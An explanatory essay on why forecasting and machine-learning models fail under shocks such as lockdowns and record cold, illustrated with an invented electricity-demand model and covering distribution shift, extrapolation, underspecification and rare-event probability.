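# Why predictive models fail under unforeseen shocks, and how to detect the failure in time

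## How a predictive model learns from the past, and what a shock changes

A predictive model is a rule, usually a computer program, that uses available information to estimate something not yet observed. Banks use such models to estimate which borrowers will default, hospitals to plan for the number of patients who will arrive, and electricity companies to decide how much power to have ready tomorrow. Analysts build the rule from past records that contain both the information (the inputs) and the result (the outcome). A fitting procedure adjusts the numbers in a formula to find the relation between inputs and outcome that gives the smallest errors on those records. Engineers call this adjustment training and say that the model learns.

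A shock is an event that abruptly changes the conditions that produced a model's training data, such as a pandemic, a war or the closure of a shipping route. The model keeps producing forecasts in the same format and with the same stated precision, but they may lose their accuracy within a day. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) puts the error of French electricity demand forecasts at around 1% in normal times and around 5% in the first weeks of lockdown.

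### Fitting a model and testing it

Electricity demand is among the easier things to forecast. According to *What can be forecast?*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, this is because temperature drives most of the demand, holidays and economic conditions have smaller effects, and a long history of demand and weather is usually available. Obst and colleagues write that forecasters typically train their models on three to five years of data. Their own model for France adds up separate curves for temperature, time of year and other variables, together with terms for the day of the week and for demand one day and one week earlier.

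A much simpler, invented model is enough to show what goes wrong. A grid operator forecasts tomorrow's demand from tomorrow's temperature and nothing else. The operator has three years of daily records, in which the temperature ranged from −5 to 30 °C. On days warmer than 15 °C demand was about 50 gigawatts (GW), and each degree below 15 °C added 1 GW. The fitted rule is therefore

forecast demand in GW = 50 + max(0, 15 − T),

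where T is the temperature in °C. A day at 10 °C gets a forecast of 55 GW, and a day at −5 °C, the coldest on record, gets 70 GW. The example ignores air conditioning. It also treats the weather forecast as exact, much as Obst and colleagues did when they fed their models observed temperatures so that errors in the weather forecast would not blur the comparison.

The fitting procedure chooses the rule's numbers to make its errors small on the days used in the fit, so those errors tend to understate how far the rule will miss on other days. Analysts therefore keep part of the records out of the fit and score the model on that part. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026), a study of the Texas grid, splits its records by date, using 2018 to 2022 for training, 2023 for choosing between versions of the model, and 2024 and 2025 for the final test. The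 operator in the example fits the rule on the first two years and scores it on the third. The errors centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.75 GW, so demand comes within 0.75 GW of the forecast on about two days in three. The average miss is about 0.6 GW, or roughly 1% of demand, which happens to match the usual French figure.

The third year is new to the model, but conditions were the same as in the first two, with the same factories and offices open and the same heaters in the same homes. A good score on that year is evidence of how the model will do on similar days, but not on a kind of day that none of the three years contained. The OTexts textbook chapter *The basic steps in a forecasting task* makes the more general point that forecasters can properly evaluate a model only once the data for the forecast period exist.

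### The assumption that the future resembles the past

The fit and the test both rely on one assumption. In its strict form, set out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), the training cases and the future cases all come from a single probability distribution over inputs and outcomes. The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in the data. For the operator, it includes many days around 10 °C, few around −5 °C, and none at −12 °C or under lockdown. The survey adds that no model can generalise to cases that bear no resemblance to its training distribution. Real shocks seldom remove all resemblance, so the useful question is which part has been lost.

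In practice forecasters work with a looser version of the assumption. *What can be forecast?* points out that forecasts rarely require an unchanging environment. Forecasters normally assume that the environment will keep changing in the same way. Demand on the Texas grid grows by about 1.7% a year, and a model can include that growth as a trend. Seasons and business cycles are also familiar kinds of change. In *Modelling our Changing World*, Castle and Hendry (2019) use the term non-stationary for data whose means and variances change over time, and they stress that these changes have several sources, which affect forecasts differently. A slow trend and a sudden jump both make data non-stationary, but a forecaster can plan for the trend.

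### Prediction intervals and coverage

Along with the single figure, a careful forecaster gives a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome a stated share of the time, often 95%. *Prediction intervals*, from the same textbook, shows that if errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the forecast. For the operator, that is 1.96 × 0.75 = 1.47, or about 1.5 GW, so the interval for a day at 10 °C is 53.5 to 56.5 GW.

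Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals. If the operator's intervals are sound, about 18 days a year should fall outside them, leaving 347 of 365 inside, a coverage of 95%. Intervals often do worse than this even without a shock. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports that nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing, a common family of time series models, contained only 71% to 87% of held-out outcomes, because the calculation leaves out sources of uncertainty such as the choice of model. Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) gives a related reason, which is that models are often less accurate on new data than their fit to old data would suggest. The operator avoids this second problem by taking the 0.75 GW from the held-out year, but the interval still measures only how far demand strayed from the rule under that year's conditions.

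### Two shocks that break the model in different ways

In case A the government orders a lockdown. Offices, shops and factories close, and demand falls by 7.5 GW at every temperature. The weather is ordinary. On a day at 10 °C the model forecasts 55 GW but actual demand is 47.5 GW, an error of ten standard deviations. A drop of this size is plausible, since *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) estimates that lockdowns lowered demand by 5.6 GW in France and 3.3 GW in Germany.

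Case B is a cold snap without a lockdown. The temperature drops to −12 °C, seven degrees below the lowest value in the records. The formula predicts 50 + 27 = 77 GW, with an interval of 75.5 to 78.5 GW, which is as narrow as on a mild day.

| | Ordinary day | Case A: lockdown | Case B: cold snap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 5 °C | 10 °C | −12 °C |
| Forecast | 60 GW | 55 GW | 77 GW |
| 95% interval | 58.5–61.5 GW | 53.5–56.5 GW | 75.5–78.5 GW |
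| Actual demand | close to 60 GW | 47.5 GW | no comparable day in the records |
| Check on the temperature | no alarm | no alarm | alarm the day before |
| Check on the errors | no alarm | alarm once the demand figure arrives | alarm only afterwards, and only if the formula fails |

Two simple checks show why the operator needs more than one detector. The first raises an alarm when tomorrow's temperature lies outside the range of the records, −5 to 30 °C. The second raises an alarm when yesterday's error exceeded three standard deviations, or 2.25 GW. In case A, the temperature check raises no alarm because 10 °C is an ordinary temperature. The error check detects the lockdown, but only after a day of bad forecasts. In case B, the temperature check raises an alarm as soon as the weather forecast arrives, while there is still time to bring more power stations into service. The error check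 can't raise one until the cold day is over.

The forecast may still be right when the temperature check raises an alarm. If each extra degree of cold keeps adding 1 GW, 77 GW is correct. But demand might climb faster as people plug in spare heaters, or level off once every heater is running at full power. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes interpolation, where an input resembles the training data, from extrapolation, where it does not, and describes failure under extrapolation as "almost guaranteed". That is too strong for a straight line extended by seven degrees. The operator has, however, lost the evidence for the forecast, and nothing in the output shows this. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, the flexible models behind most current AI. A network performs the same operation on strange inputs as on familiar ones, so it answers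 "with the same fluency".

More flexible models can behave worse here than the operator's straight line. *Nonlinear Temperature Sensitivity of Residential Electricity Demand* (2025) compares two ways of relating household demand to temperature. One predicts that demand starts to fall once the temperature drops below −13.3 °C, which is implausible when people are heating their homes. The other predicts no such decline until −16.2 °C, colder than any cold wave in the records.

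### The names of the shifts

Case A is a relation shift, meaning that the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. Demand on a 10 °C day used to be 55 GW and is now 47.5 GW. More specifically, it is a level shift, in which the average outcome jumps to a new level and stays there. The base of the formula has dropped from 50 to 42.5 GW, but each degree of cold still adds 1 GW. Unless somebody corrects the model, its forecasts will be 7.5 GW too high every day until the lockdown ends.

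An input shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. A winter with thirty days below freezing instead of the usual ten is an input shift, but it is harmless for the operator because the records contain such days and the formula handles them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Case B is also an input shift if the formula still holds at −12 °C, but the operator cannot check this because the old records contain no days at that temperature. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that when new inputs fall outside the old range, the usual measure of relation shift becomes ill-defined and nobody can estimate it from data.

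Which name fits also depends on what the operator records. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) observes that relation shifts are common in tables of data because the tables lack variables that matter. In case A the missing variable is the lockdown. If the operator had included a lockdown column, it would have held 0 on every day of the three years and 1 on the first day of lockdown, and a check on the inputs would have caught the change. The model would still have had no basis for a forecast, because it had no past day with a 1 to learn from.

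The technical literature mostly calls an input shift "covariate shift" and a relation shift "concept shift" or "concept drift", but usage varies. Some definitions of concept shift require the inputs to stay the same, while *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) requires only that the relation change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses the term for the appearance of categories that the training data did not contain.

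Out-of-distribution is a looser term that covers any case unlike those in the training distribution. A day at −12 °C qualifies. A lockdown day qualifies only if the distribution includes demand as well as temperature, because its temperature is ordinary. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) therefore says that whoever builds a detector should define the distribution to suit the application. Being out-of-distribution is also a matter of degree. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes an image classifier that lost about 13% of its accuracy when the brightness of the pictures changed but still got more than 80% of them right. It isn't obvious whether those pictures were out-of-distribution, and the operator would have the same difficulty classifying a day at −6 °C.

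### Extreme, unfamiliar and unimagined events

An extreme event need not be unfamiliar, though people often describe shocks as extreme events. The operator's coldest recorded day, at −5 °C and 70 GW, is both extreme and familiar. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) defines a heatwave as at least three consecutive days with maximum temperatures above the 95th percentile for the month, and defines a cold snap correspondingly for low temperatures. By these definitions, extreme weather made up between 6.2% and 9.8% of the test hours on five grids, so several years of training data contain many such hours. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a guide to risk for the offshore industry, uses "perfect storm" for a rare event whose mechanisms experts understand well enough to calculate its probability.

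A lockdown day at 5 °C is the reverse. Demand is 60 − 7.5 = 52.5 GW, which the operator has met on hundreds of mild days, but the records contain no day like it. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) found no historically similar event since the construction of the present grid. Case B is both extreme and unfamiliar, which may be why people so readily think of cold snaps as the typical shock. An alarm triggered only by very high or very low demand would miss the lockdown day at 5 °C.

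The people who run a model may have imagined an event that is unfamiliar to it. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) start from the distinction between known unknowns and unknown unknowns, which Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made famous in 2002. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, divides surprising extreme events into three types: those unknown to everyone, those known to others but not to the analysts, and those the analysts considered but dismissed as too improbable. The Norwegian guide, to which Aven contributed, uses the same three types.

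Forecasters can also name an event, without calling it negligible, and still leave it out of their numbers. In February 2026, the US Energy Information Administration's monthly *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast an average Brent crude oil price of $58 a barrel for the year. It assumed that Iranian oil production would remain stable, and acknowledged in the same paragraph that a conflict affecting the Strait of Hormuz could reduce oil exports from the Middle East. The strait closed later that year. The $58 forecast was conditional on no such conflict occurring, but a reader who took the figure from the summary table would not have seen that condition.

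This difference determines how the grid operator can prepare. If "lockdown" is on a list of risks, the operator can subtract 5 or 10 GW from every forecast in advance and see which power stations would have to shut down. The operator can't do this for an event that isn't on the list, and then depends on checks that don't require knowing the cause, such as those on the temperature and the errors.

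## Why accuracy collapses when conditions change

A shock can ruin a model's accuracy through several mechanisms, and the lockdown and the cold snap affect the grid operator's model through different ones. A fix for one mechanism often does nothing for the others.

### Forecasts that return to an old average

The operator's temperature rule does not use recent demand, so in case A its forecast is off by 7.5 GW every day. Most working models, including the French one, also use demand from previous days, so they start to correct the error as soon as low figures arrive, but they correct only part of it.

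Take a run of days at 10 °C, so that temperature drops out of the problem, and a model of the form

y(t) = m + r(y(t−1) − m) + e(t).

Here y(t) is demand on day t, m is average demand at that temperature (55 GW), and e(t) is a random disturbance that averages zero. The number r, set here to 0.6, is the share of yesterday's departure from the average that carries over to today. If yesterday's demand was 57 GW, the forecast is 55 + 0.6 × 2 = 56.2 GW. Econometricians call this an equilibrium-correction model because its forecasts move back towards m.

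The lockdown changes the average from m to a new value m*, 47.5 GW, and demand drops there at once. The forecast for the first day is 55 GW, because the day before was normal, and it misses by 7.5 GW. For the second day the model starts from 47.5 GW and forecasts 55 + 0.6 × (47.5 − 55) = 50.5 GW, which is 3 GW too high. The third day's forecast uses the same input and misses by the same 3 GW. In symbols, the miss on every day after the first is

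m + r(m* − m) − m* = (1 − r)(m − m*) = 0.4 × 7.5 = 3 GW.

This expression does not depend on time, so the error lasts until somebody re-estimates m. For a forecast h days ahead, r^h replaces r, and the miss grows to 4.8 GW at two days and 7.3 GW at a week. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) derive this general form for economic series in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*. In their set-up, the series moves gradually to its new average at the rate r instead of dropping at once, so the next-day miss is 3 GW from the first day.

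The crudest forecast, "same as yesterday", recovers faster. The table gives the size of the error on the first three days, in GW, excluding random disturbances.

| What demand does | Temperature rule | Model with r = 0.6 | "Same as yesterday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops 7.5 GW at once and stays down | 7.5, 7.5, 7.5 | 7.5, 3, 3 | 7.5, 0, 0 |
| Slides towards a level 7.5 GW lower | 3, 4.8, 5.9 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 1.8, 1.1 |
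| Drops 7.5 GW for one day, then recovers | 7.5, 0, 0 | 7.5, 4.5, 0 | 7.5, 7.5, 0 |

Simple methods do not necessarily cope better with shocks. The temperature rule is simple too, and it does worst when the drop lasts. "Same as yesterday" recovers because it contains no long-run average that can go out of date, but it is less accurate in ordinary times. At a constant temperature, its typical error is about 12% larger than that of the model with r = 0.6. If the temperature falls overnight from 10 to 5 °C, it also misses the whole 5 GW rise. A one-day closure makes it wrong twice, on the day of the closure and on the day after.

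The advantage can still be large in practice. Castle and colleagues fitted two models to monthly UK output for 2019 and 2020, then forecast the next eighteen months. The first used only the previous month's output and fitted the lockdown year very poorly. The second had extra terms for the lockdown months and fitted them closely, but forecast far worse. The unexplained collapse in output pushes the first model's estimate of r towards 1, and at r = 1 the formula reduces to "same as last month". The review *Forecasting (2020)* reports more generally that several of the changes that protect equilibrium-correction models against shifts turn them into naive forecasts, which are often hard to beat.

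In the 1990s the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry built a theory of forecasting on two assumptions, that every model is partly wrong and that economies occasionally shift abruptly. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) uses this theory to show that even a model that exactly matches the process behind the past data gives biased forecasts after the average shifts. Leaving out a relevant variable makes forecasts less precise but does not bias them while conditions hold. If every parameter except the average changes, the errors grow but still average zero. Suppose each degree of cold now adds 1.2 GW to electricity demand instead of 1, while average demand over the winter stays the same. The forecasts will be too low on cold days and too high on mild ones, and the errors will cancel over the season. Even with an average error of zero, an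 operator can still run out of power on the coldest day.

### Forecasts beyond the range of the data

In case B, the cold snap, each type of model extrapolates differently. The operator's formula extends its straight line to 77 GW.

A decision tree sorts past days into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the day was colder than −3 °C, and forecasts the average demand of the group. The coldest group in the operator's data runs from −5 to −3 °C and averages about 69 GW, so a day at −12 °C gets a forecast of 69 GW, as would a day at −40 °C. Random forests, which average many trees, have the same limit. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) notes that their predictions always stay within the range of outcomes in the training data, and reports that ordinary linear regression beat a random forest at forecasting corn yields in Iowa. In the simulations of *Progression* (2024), the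 standard random forest ranked last in every test where conditions shifted beyond the training data, while a variant that fits straight lines did much better.

*Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) reports an example of this collapse in XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees. The test data included a day of exceptional stress, when one input reached 15.3 against a training maximum of 7.5. XGBoost was the strongest model for some of the quantities in the study, but for two others its squared errors were about 13 and 114 times as large as those from predicting the average. The study recommends neural networks for mobile networks that face such days, though one extreme day is weak evidence for general advice.

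A neural network's forecasts outside its training data depend on its building blocks. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLU), which compute max(0, x), the same function as in the operator's temperature rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the predictions of such networks become straight lines almost as soon as inputs leave the range of the training data. They proved this for two-layer networks under idealised training and observed it in experiments with deeper ones. Trained on the operator's records, such a network would forecast about 70 GW at −5 °C and extend the slope it had learned there to colder temperatures. A slope of 0.8 GW per degree gives 75.6 GW at −12 °C, and a slope of 1.3 gives 79.1 GW. The records contain few days near −5 °C, so they provide little evidence of which slope is right.

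Xu and colleagues also trained these networks on curved relations, including quadratics, cosines and square roots, and the networks failed on all three outside the training range. They matched straight-line relations well, provided the training data varied in every direction. A lockdown column that holds 0 on every past day breaks that condition because it never varies. *Exactness at Inference* measured a network of GELU units, a smoothed version of ReLU, and found that its predictions diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

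Recent weather forecasts show that learned models can predict conditions beyond those they were trained on. AI weather models that issue a single figure understate record heat, and by more when the record is broken by a wider margin. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the record* that this need not be a failure to extrapolate, because a model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the extremes. They tested four AI systems that issue many possible outcomes instead, on land temperatures and winds that broke the local records of 1979 to 2021. For heat and cold, these systems beat the leading physics-based ensemble at almost every lead time, though their advantage in wind shrank for records broken by wider margins. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical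 weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that 39–45% of heat records lay above every member of the physics ensemble, against 9–21% for two AI ensembles.

One likely reason is that weather models learn from the whole globe, so a local record is not new to them in the way that −12 °C is new to the operator. A temperature unheard of in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a range check on a single input would overstate how unfamiliar such a day is to the model.

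### Equally good models that disagree

Even models of the right type may fit the same data equally well but give different predictions outside it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that score equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, then decide which model the user gets.

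Their simplest example is an epidemic. The standard SIR model divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Its two parameters are the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can therefore estimate β − 1/D from early case counts, but not β and D separately. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the growth rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day. With β = 1.2 and D = 1, it is also 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. Infections double about every three and a half days in both versions, so they fit the early data equally well.

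The forecasts from the two pairs of β and D diverge at the peak. In the SIR model, the largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD. The first pair has R = 3 and a peak of 30%, and the second has R = 1.2 and a peak of 1.5%. In a city of a million people, that is 300,000 infected at once or 15,000. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the SIR model itself, so the model had exactly the right form, but the forecast still depended on the starting value of D used in the fitting.

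Using real data, researchers built 1,000 versions of a linear model that predicts eye pressure from genetic variants. Each version used a different selection of variants that almost always occur together. The versions performed similarly on British participants, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. How well a version ranked in one group was a poor guide to its rank in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

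D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures caused by flawed data, such as a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining would reproduce that fault every time. Underspecified models fail in different ways from one training run to the next, so an operator can look for the problem by comparing runs. If ten networks trained on the same records agree at 5 °C but range from 70 to 80 GW at −12 °C, the records do not determine the answer at the lower temperature. Agreement there would be less conclusive, since all ten might share the same mistake.

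### What no method can learn without assumptions

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that under certain premises no algorithm can work out how a pattern in past data continues under new conditions. The algorithm receives past cases with outcomes and new cases without them, and must sort the new cases into two classes. Three assumptions might help it: that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, that the new inputs resemble the old ones, and that some single rule in the family it considers works well on both.

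The first assumption guarantees very little, even though it rules out a relation shift altogether. Suppose the past cases lie at the odd-numbered marks of a fine ruler, all in class 0, and the new cases lie at the even-numbered marks, all in class 1. No point has changed its class, and a finer ruler brings the two sets of inputs as close together as one likes. Yet a rule that always predicts class 0 fits the past perfectly and is wrong on every new case. The paper shows that the unchanged relation, combined with only one of the other two assumptions, is not enough to guarantee success. For any learning procedure and any amount of data, there is a situation in which, with probability at least one half, the procedure does no better than a coin toss.

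The proof constructs two worlds that produce identical data for the learner but opposite outcomes for the new cases. The operator faces a similar pair at −12 °C. The three years of records are the same in both, but demand reaches 77 GW in one and levels off at 70 GW in the other. Any forecast must miss by at least 3.5 GW in one of them, and a forecast of 73.5 GW misses by that much in both.

A related result sets out what determines the error. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives it in this form, for a model trained only on past cases:

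error on new cases ≤ lowest error any rule in the family could reach on them + 2C√(V/n) + 2 × (change in the relation) + 2 × (change in the inputs).

Here n is the number of past cases, V measures how flexible the family of rules is, and C is a constant. Quadrupling the number of past cases halves the only term that contains n and leaves the last two terms unchanged. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that a forecaster can estimate the change in the inputs from the new inputs alone, but usually needs some new outcomes to estimate the remaining obstacle. The formula gives an upper limit, and actual errors may be much lower.

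The theorems concern the worst case, but real shifts are not arbitrary. The opponent in the proof picks the outcomes that hurt a given learner most, whereas a government orders a lockdown for reasons unrelated to the operator's formula. Ben-David and colleagues say that adapting to new conditions clearly works in practice for animals, people and machines. The second and third assumptions together guarantee that it works even for the simplest algorithm. In case A, the shift changed only the base demand and not the effect of temperature, so one day of lockdown demand is enough to estimate the new base to within about 0.75 GW. But the operator still has to make an assumption, here that each degree adds 1 GW during the lockdown as it did before. The old records cannot confirm this, so somebody who knows how people heat their homes has to judge it.

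### People who respond to the shock and to the forecast

People act on what they expect, so a forecast can affect an epidemic or an economy in a way it cannot affect a storm. *Covid-19 & implications for macro forecasting* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2022) describes a feedback loop during the pandemic. Cases grow exponentially, the government imposes a lockdown, output falls, cases fall some weeks later, and the government relaxes the lockdown. A model fitted to the first stage projects continued growth, which the lockdown then stops.

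The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people adapt to the policies they live under, so a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Economists now call this the Lucas critique. The standard example is the old observation that unemployment was low when inflation was high. If a government keeps inflation high to exploit this, workers come to expect it and demand higher wages, and the extra employment disappears. In 1947 Lawrence Klein had already asked whether a forecaster should use equations fitted to peacetime behaviour to predict employment in a war.

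For the operator, the equivalent is a new tariff that makes electricity expensive on cold days. Households turn down their heating, and each degree of cold adds 0.7 GW to demand instead of 1 GW. All three years of records come from the old tariff, so they don't show this response.

The forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose the operator announces that demand will reach 77 GW at −12 °C and appeals to the public to save power, and demand peaks at 72 GW. The forecast was 5 GW too high, but it may have been right about demand without the appeal. Scoring it against the 72 GW, or retraining on that day without accounting for the appeal, would lead the model to underestimate demand on cold days.

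Misreported behavior can also distort the data. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, cite a study in Kenya in which 12% of people said they did not wear masks, while direct observation put the figure near 90%. In their simulation, a health authority that takes such reports at face value overestimates compliance and acts too weakly or too late. They conclude that a forecast is best read as a projection of past trends under the model's assumptions.

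Some forecasting models that fail are still useful for policy, despite the Lucas critique. Even during the lockdown, the operator's rule correctly predicts how much more power a five-degree drop in temperature will require.

### What more data and causal models can cure

More data from the same conditions would not prevent these errors. With thirty years of ordinary records instead of three, the operator could estimate average demand at 10 °C more precisely, but the forecast for the first day of lockdown would still miss by 7.5 GW. The decision tree would only average more days between −5 and −3 °C. Better case counts would give a more precise estimate of the epidemic's growth rate but would not separate β from D, and more years under the old tariff would add no evidence about the new one.

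A longer record helps if it happens to cover different conditions, such as an earlier epidemic or a day at −12 °C, but such events are rare. Adding new days to a long record helps only slowly. After thirty days of lockdown, refitting the base of the temperature rule on all 1,125 days lowers it by only about 0.2 GW, when it needs to fall by 7.5 GW.

A causal or mechanistic model starts from how the outcome comes about. The operator might write down how fast homes lose heat, how many heaters there are and how much power each draws, instead of fitting a curve to past demand. This helps most with extrapolation. Heat loss rises roughly in proportion to the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature, which justifies the straight line, and the heaters' total capacity sets the point where heating demand stops rising. Engineers can measure heat loss and heater capacity without waiting for a day at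 −12 °C. Neural networks can also use this kind of knowledge. Xu and colleagues found that networks for tasks such as finding shortest paths extrapolated to larger problems when the designers had built the known non-linear steps into them.

Outside knowledge also reduces underspecification. In the epidemic example, the form of the equations was not enough, but patient studies can supply D and contact surveys can inform β. In the terms of Ben-David and colleagues, a mechanism supplies the assumption that the data cannot, and the forecast's accuracy then depends on that assumption.

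Level shifts are harder. A model that adds up demand from offices, factories, shops and homes can estimate the effect of a lockdown once the government has announced which of them will close, but it can't forecast the announcement. If a model omits the cause of a shift, its forecasts stay as biased as any other model's. Castle and colleagues therefore conclude that variables with a real causal effect need not produce better forecasts than others when averages shift. People's responses are similarly hard to model. Memon and colleagues propose models in which policies are actions and behaviour reacts to them, but someone still has to estimate how people will react to an untried policy. Their three case studies are deliberately small demonstrations and don't show that these models forecast better in a real epidemic.

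A sound mechanism does not guarantee accuracy either. The equations in a physics-based weather model still hold when a local record is broken, yet the physics ensemble did worse than the AI systems on record heat. Wessel and colleagues found that the physics ensemble forecast records too rarely. They occurred 1.48 times as often as it forecast, against 0.97 times for the better of the two AI ensembles. Van Velthoven and colleagues, who checked the forecasts against a different reconstruction of the weather, found instead that the physics ensemble forecast the deepest heat records too often.

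## Estimating the odds of events with few or no precedents

A grid operator who knows how the model would fail in a lockdown or at −12 °C still has to decide how much to spend preparing for such events. That depends on how likely they are, and the historical record may contain only one or none.

### What a quiet record can rule out

An event that has not happened in the past 30 years can still have a nonzero chance of happening. Even an event with a 2% chance every year will probably be missing from a 30-year record.

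Let p be the chance in a single year, and assume that p stays the same and that one year has no influence on the next. The probability of 30 quiet years is then (1 − p)^30. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have made the quiet record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains solves

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05,

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095. The data alone therefore allow a yearly chance of up to 9.5%. At that rate, the chance of at least one event in the next ten years is 1 − 0.905^10, or 63%. Dividing 3 by the number of quiet years gives a quick approximation, here 10%. It would take about 300 quiet years to bring the bound below 1%.

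The 9.5% is an upper limit, and the same record is consistent with a chance of one in a million. A longer record narrows the range, but slowly. One event in 100 years still leaves a 95% range of 0.03% to 5.4% for the annual chance. The calculation assumes that the chance stayed the same throughout, but medicine, trade and government were different a century ago.

### Why one pandemic in 5,000 stores counts about once

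A retailer with 5,000 stores might seem to have plenty of evidence about pandemics after living through one, since every store has its own sales record. But the same event hit all of them in the same weeks. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would pin down an average equally well. For n stores whose forecast errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, it is

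n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 5,000 stores with a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.9, the effective sample size is 1.1. Even at a correlation of 0.5 it is only 2.0, and adding stores cannot raise it above 1/ρ. The store data show how one pandemic affected city centres and suburbs differently, but they provide almost no evidence of how often pandemics occur or how much the next one will differ.

Published evaluations can have the same weakness. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model on 162,751 heat records from 2020 alone. They defined records separately for each cell of a global grid, and acknowledge that one event may therefore count many times across neighbouring cells. They also repeated the comparison for 2018 and got the same ranking, which is stronger evidence than many thousands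 of extra cells from 2020 would be.

### Extrapolating from milder events

The zero-event bound ignores near misses. If the operator has never seen −12 °C, it matters whether the coldest days reached −11 °C or only −4 °C. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values, uses this information.

In its peaks-over-threshold method, the analyst picks a high threshold and keeps only the events beyond it. For a wide range of processes, the amounts by which events exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow one formula, the generalised Pareto distribution:

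P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes the typical size of an excess, and the tail shape ξ determines how quickly large excesses become rare. If ξ is negative, excesses cannot be larger than σ/|ξ|. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and very large excesses remain possible.

Suppose the weather service gives the operator 30 years of temperatures, and the operator sets the threshold at −3 °C. Consecutive cold days are not independent, so the operator counts each cold spell once, by its coldest day. Thirty spells fall below the threshold, one a year on average, and σ is 1.5 °C. A temperature of −12 °C is an excess of 9 °C.

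| Tail shape ξ | Chance that a spell reaches −12 °C | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | never (the limit is −10.5 °C) |
| −0.1 | 0.01% | once in about 9,500 years |
| 0 | 0.25% | once in about 400 years |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | once in about 110 years |
| 0.2 | 1.9% | once in about 50 years |

With 30 spells and a ξ near zero, the standard error of the estimated ξ is about 1/√30, or 0.18, so the data are compatible with every row of the table. In a real fit, σ would change along with ξ, which narrows the spread somewhat. If the average excess stays at 1.5 °C, the estimates still range from never to once in about 100 years.

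The method still improves on the bare count, which could not rule out a chance of 9.5% a year. But it also assumes that an unprecedented cold spell comes about in the same way as milder ones, and it estimates the odds of the temperature, not of the demand that would follow.

### Removing the strongest storms from a model's training data

Learned models also have to infer extreme events from mild ones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested how well they do this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data do not contain it. The researchers created gray swans by deleting strong storms from the data.

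They used FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the global atmosphere in six-hour steps, and trained it on a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2015. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at sea level, so one version of the training data left out every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5, the strongest classes, and a quarter of the data. A control version left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. Two more versions each left out the strong storms of only one ocean region, the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Including the full data, there were five training sets. The team trained five networks on each set from different random starting values, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

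Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a clear example. The networks trained on the full data and on the control data produced 255 forecasts each, and almost all reached Category 5, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken at first, and they kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. A reader of those forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm, with nothing in the output to suggest an error. The results were similar across the 20 storms. These networks forecast weakening even when they started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data. The control networks had just as little data and did well, so the missing storms caused the failure.

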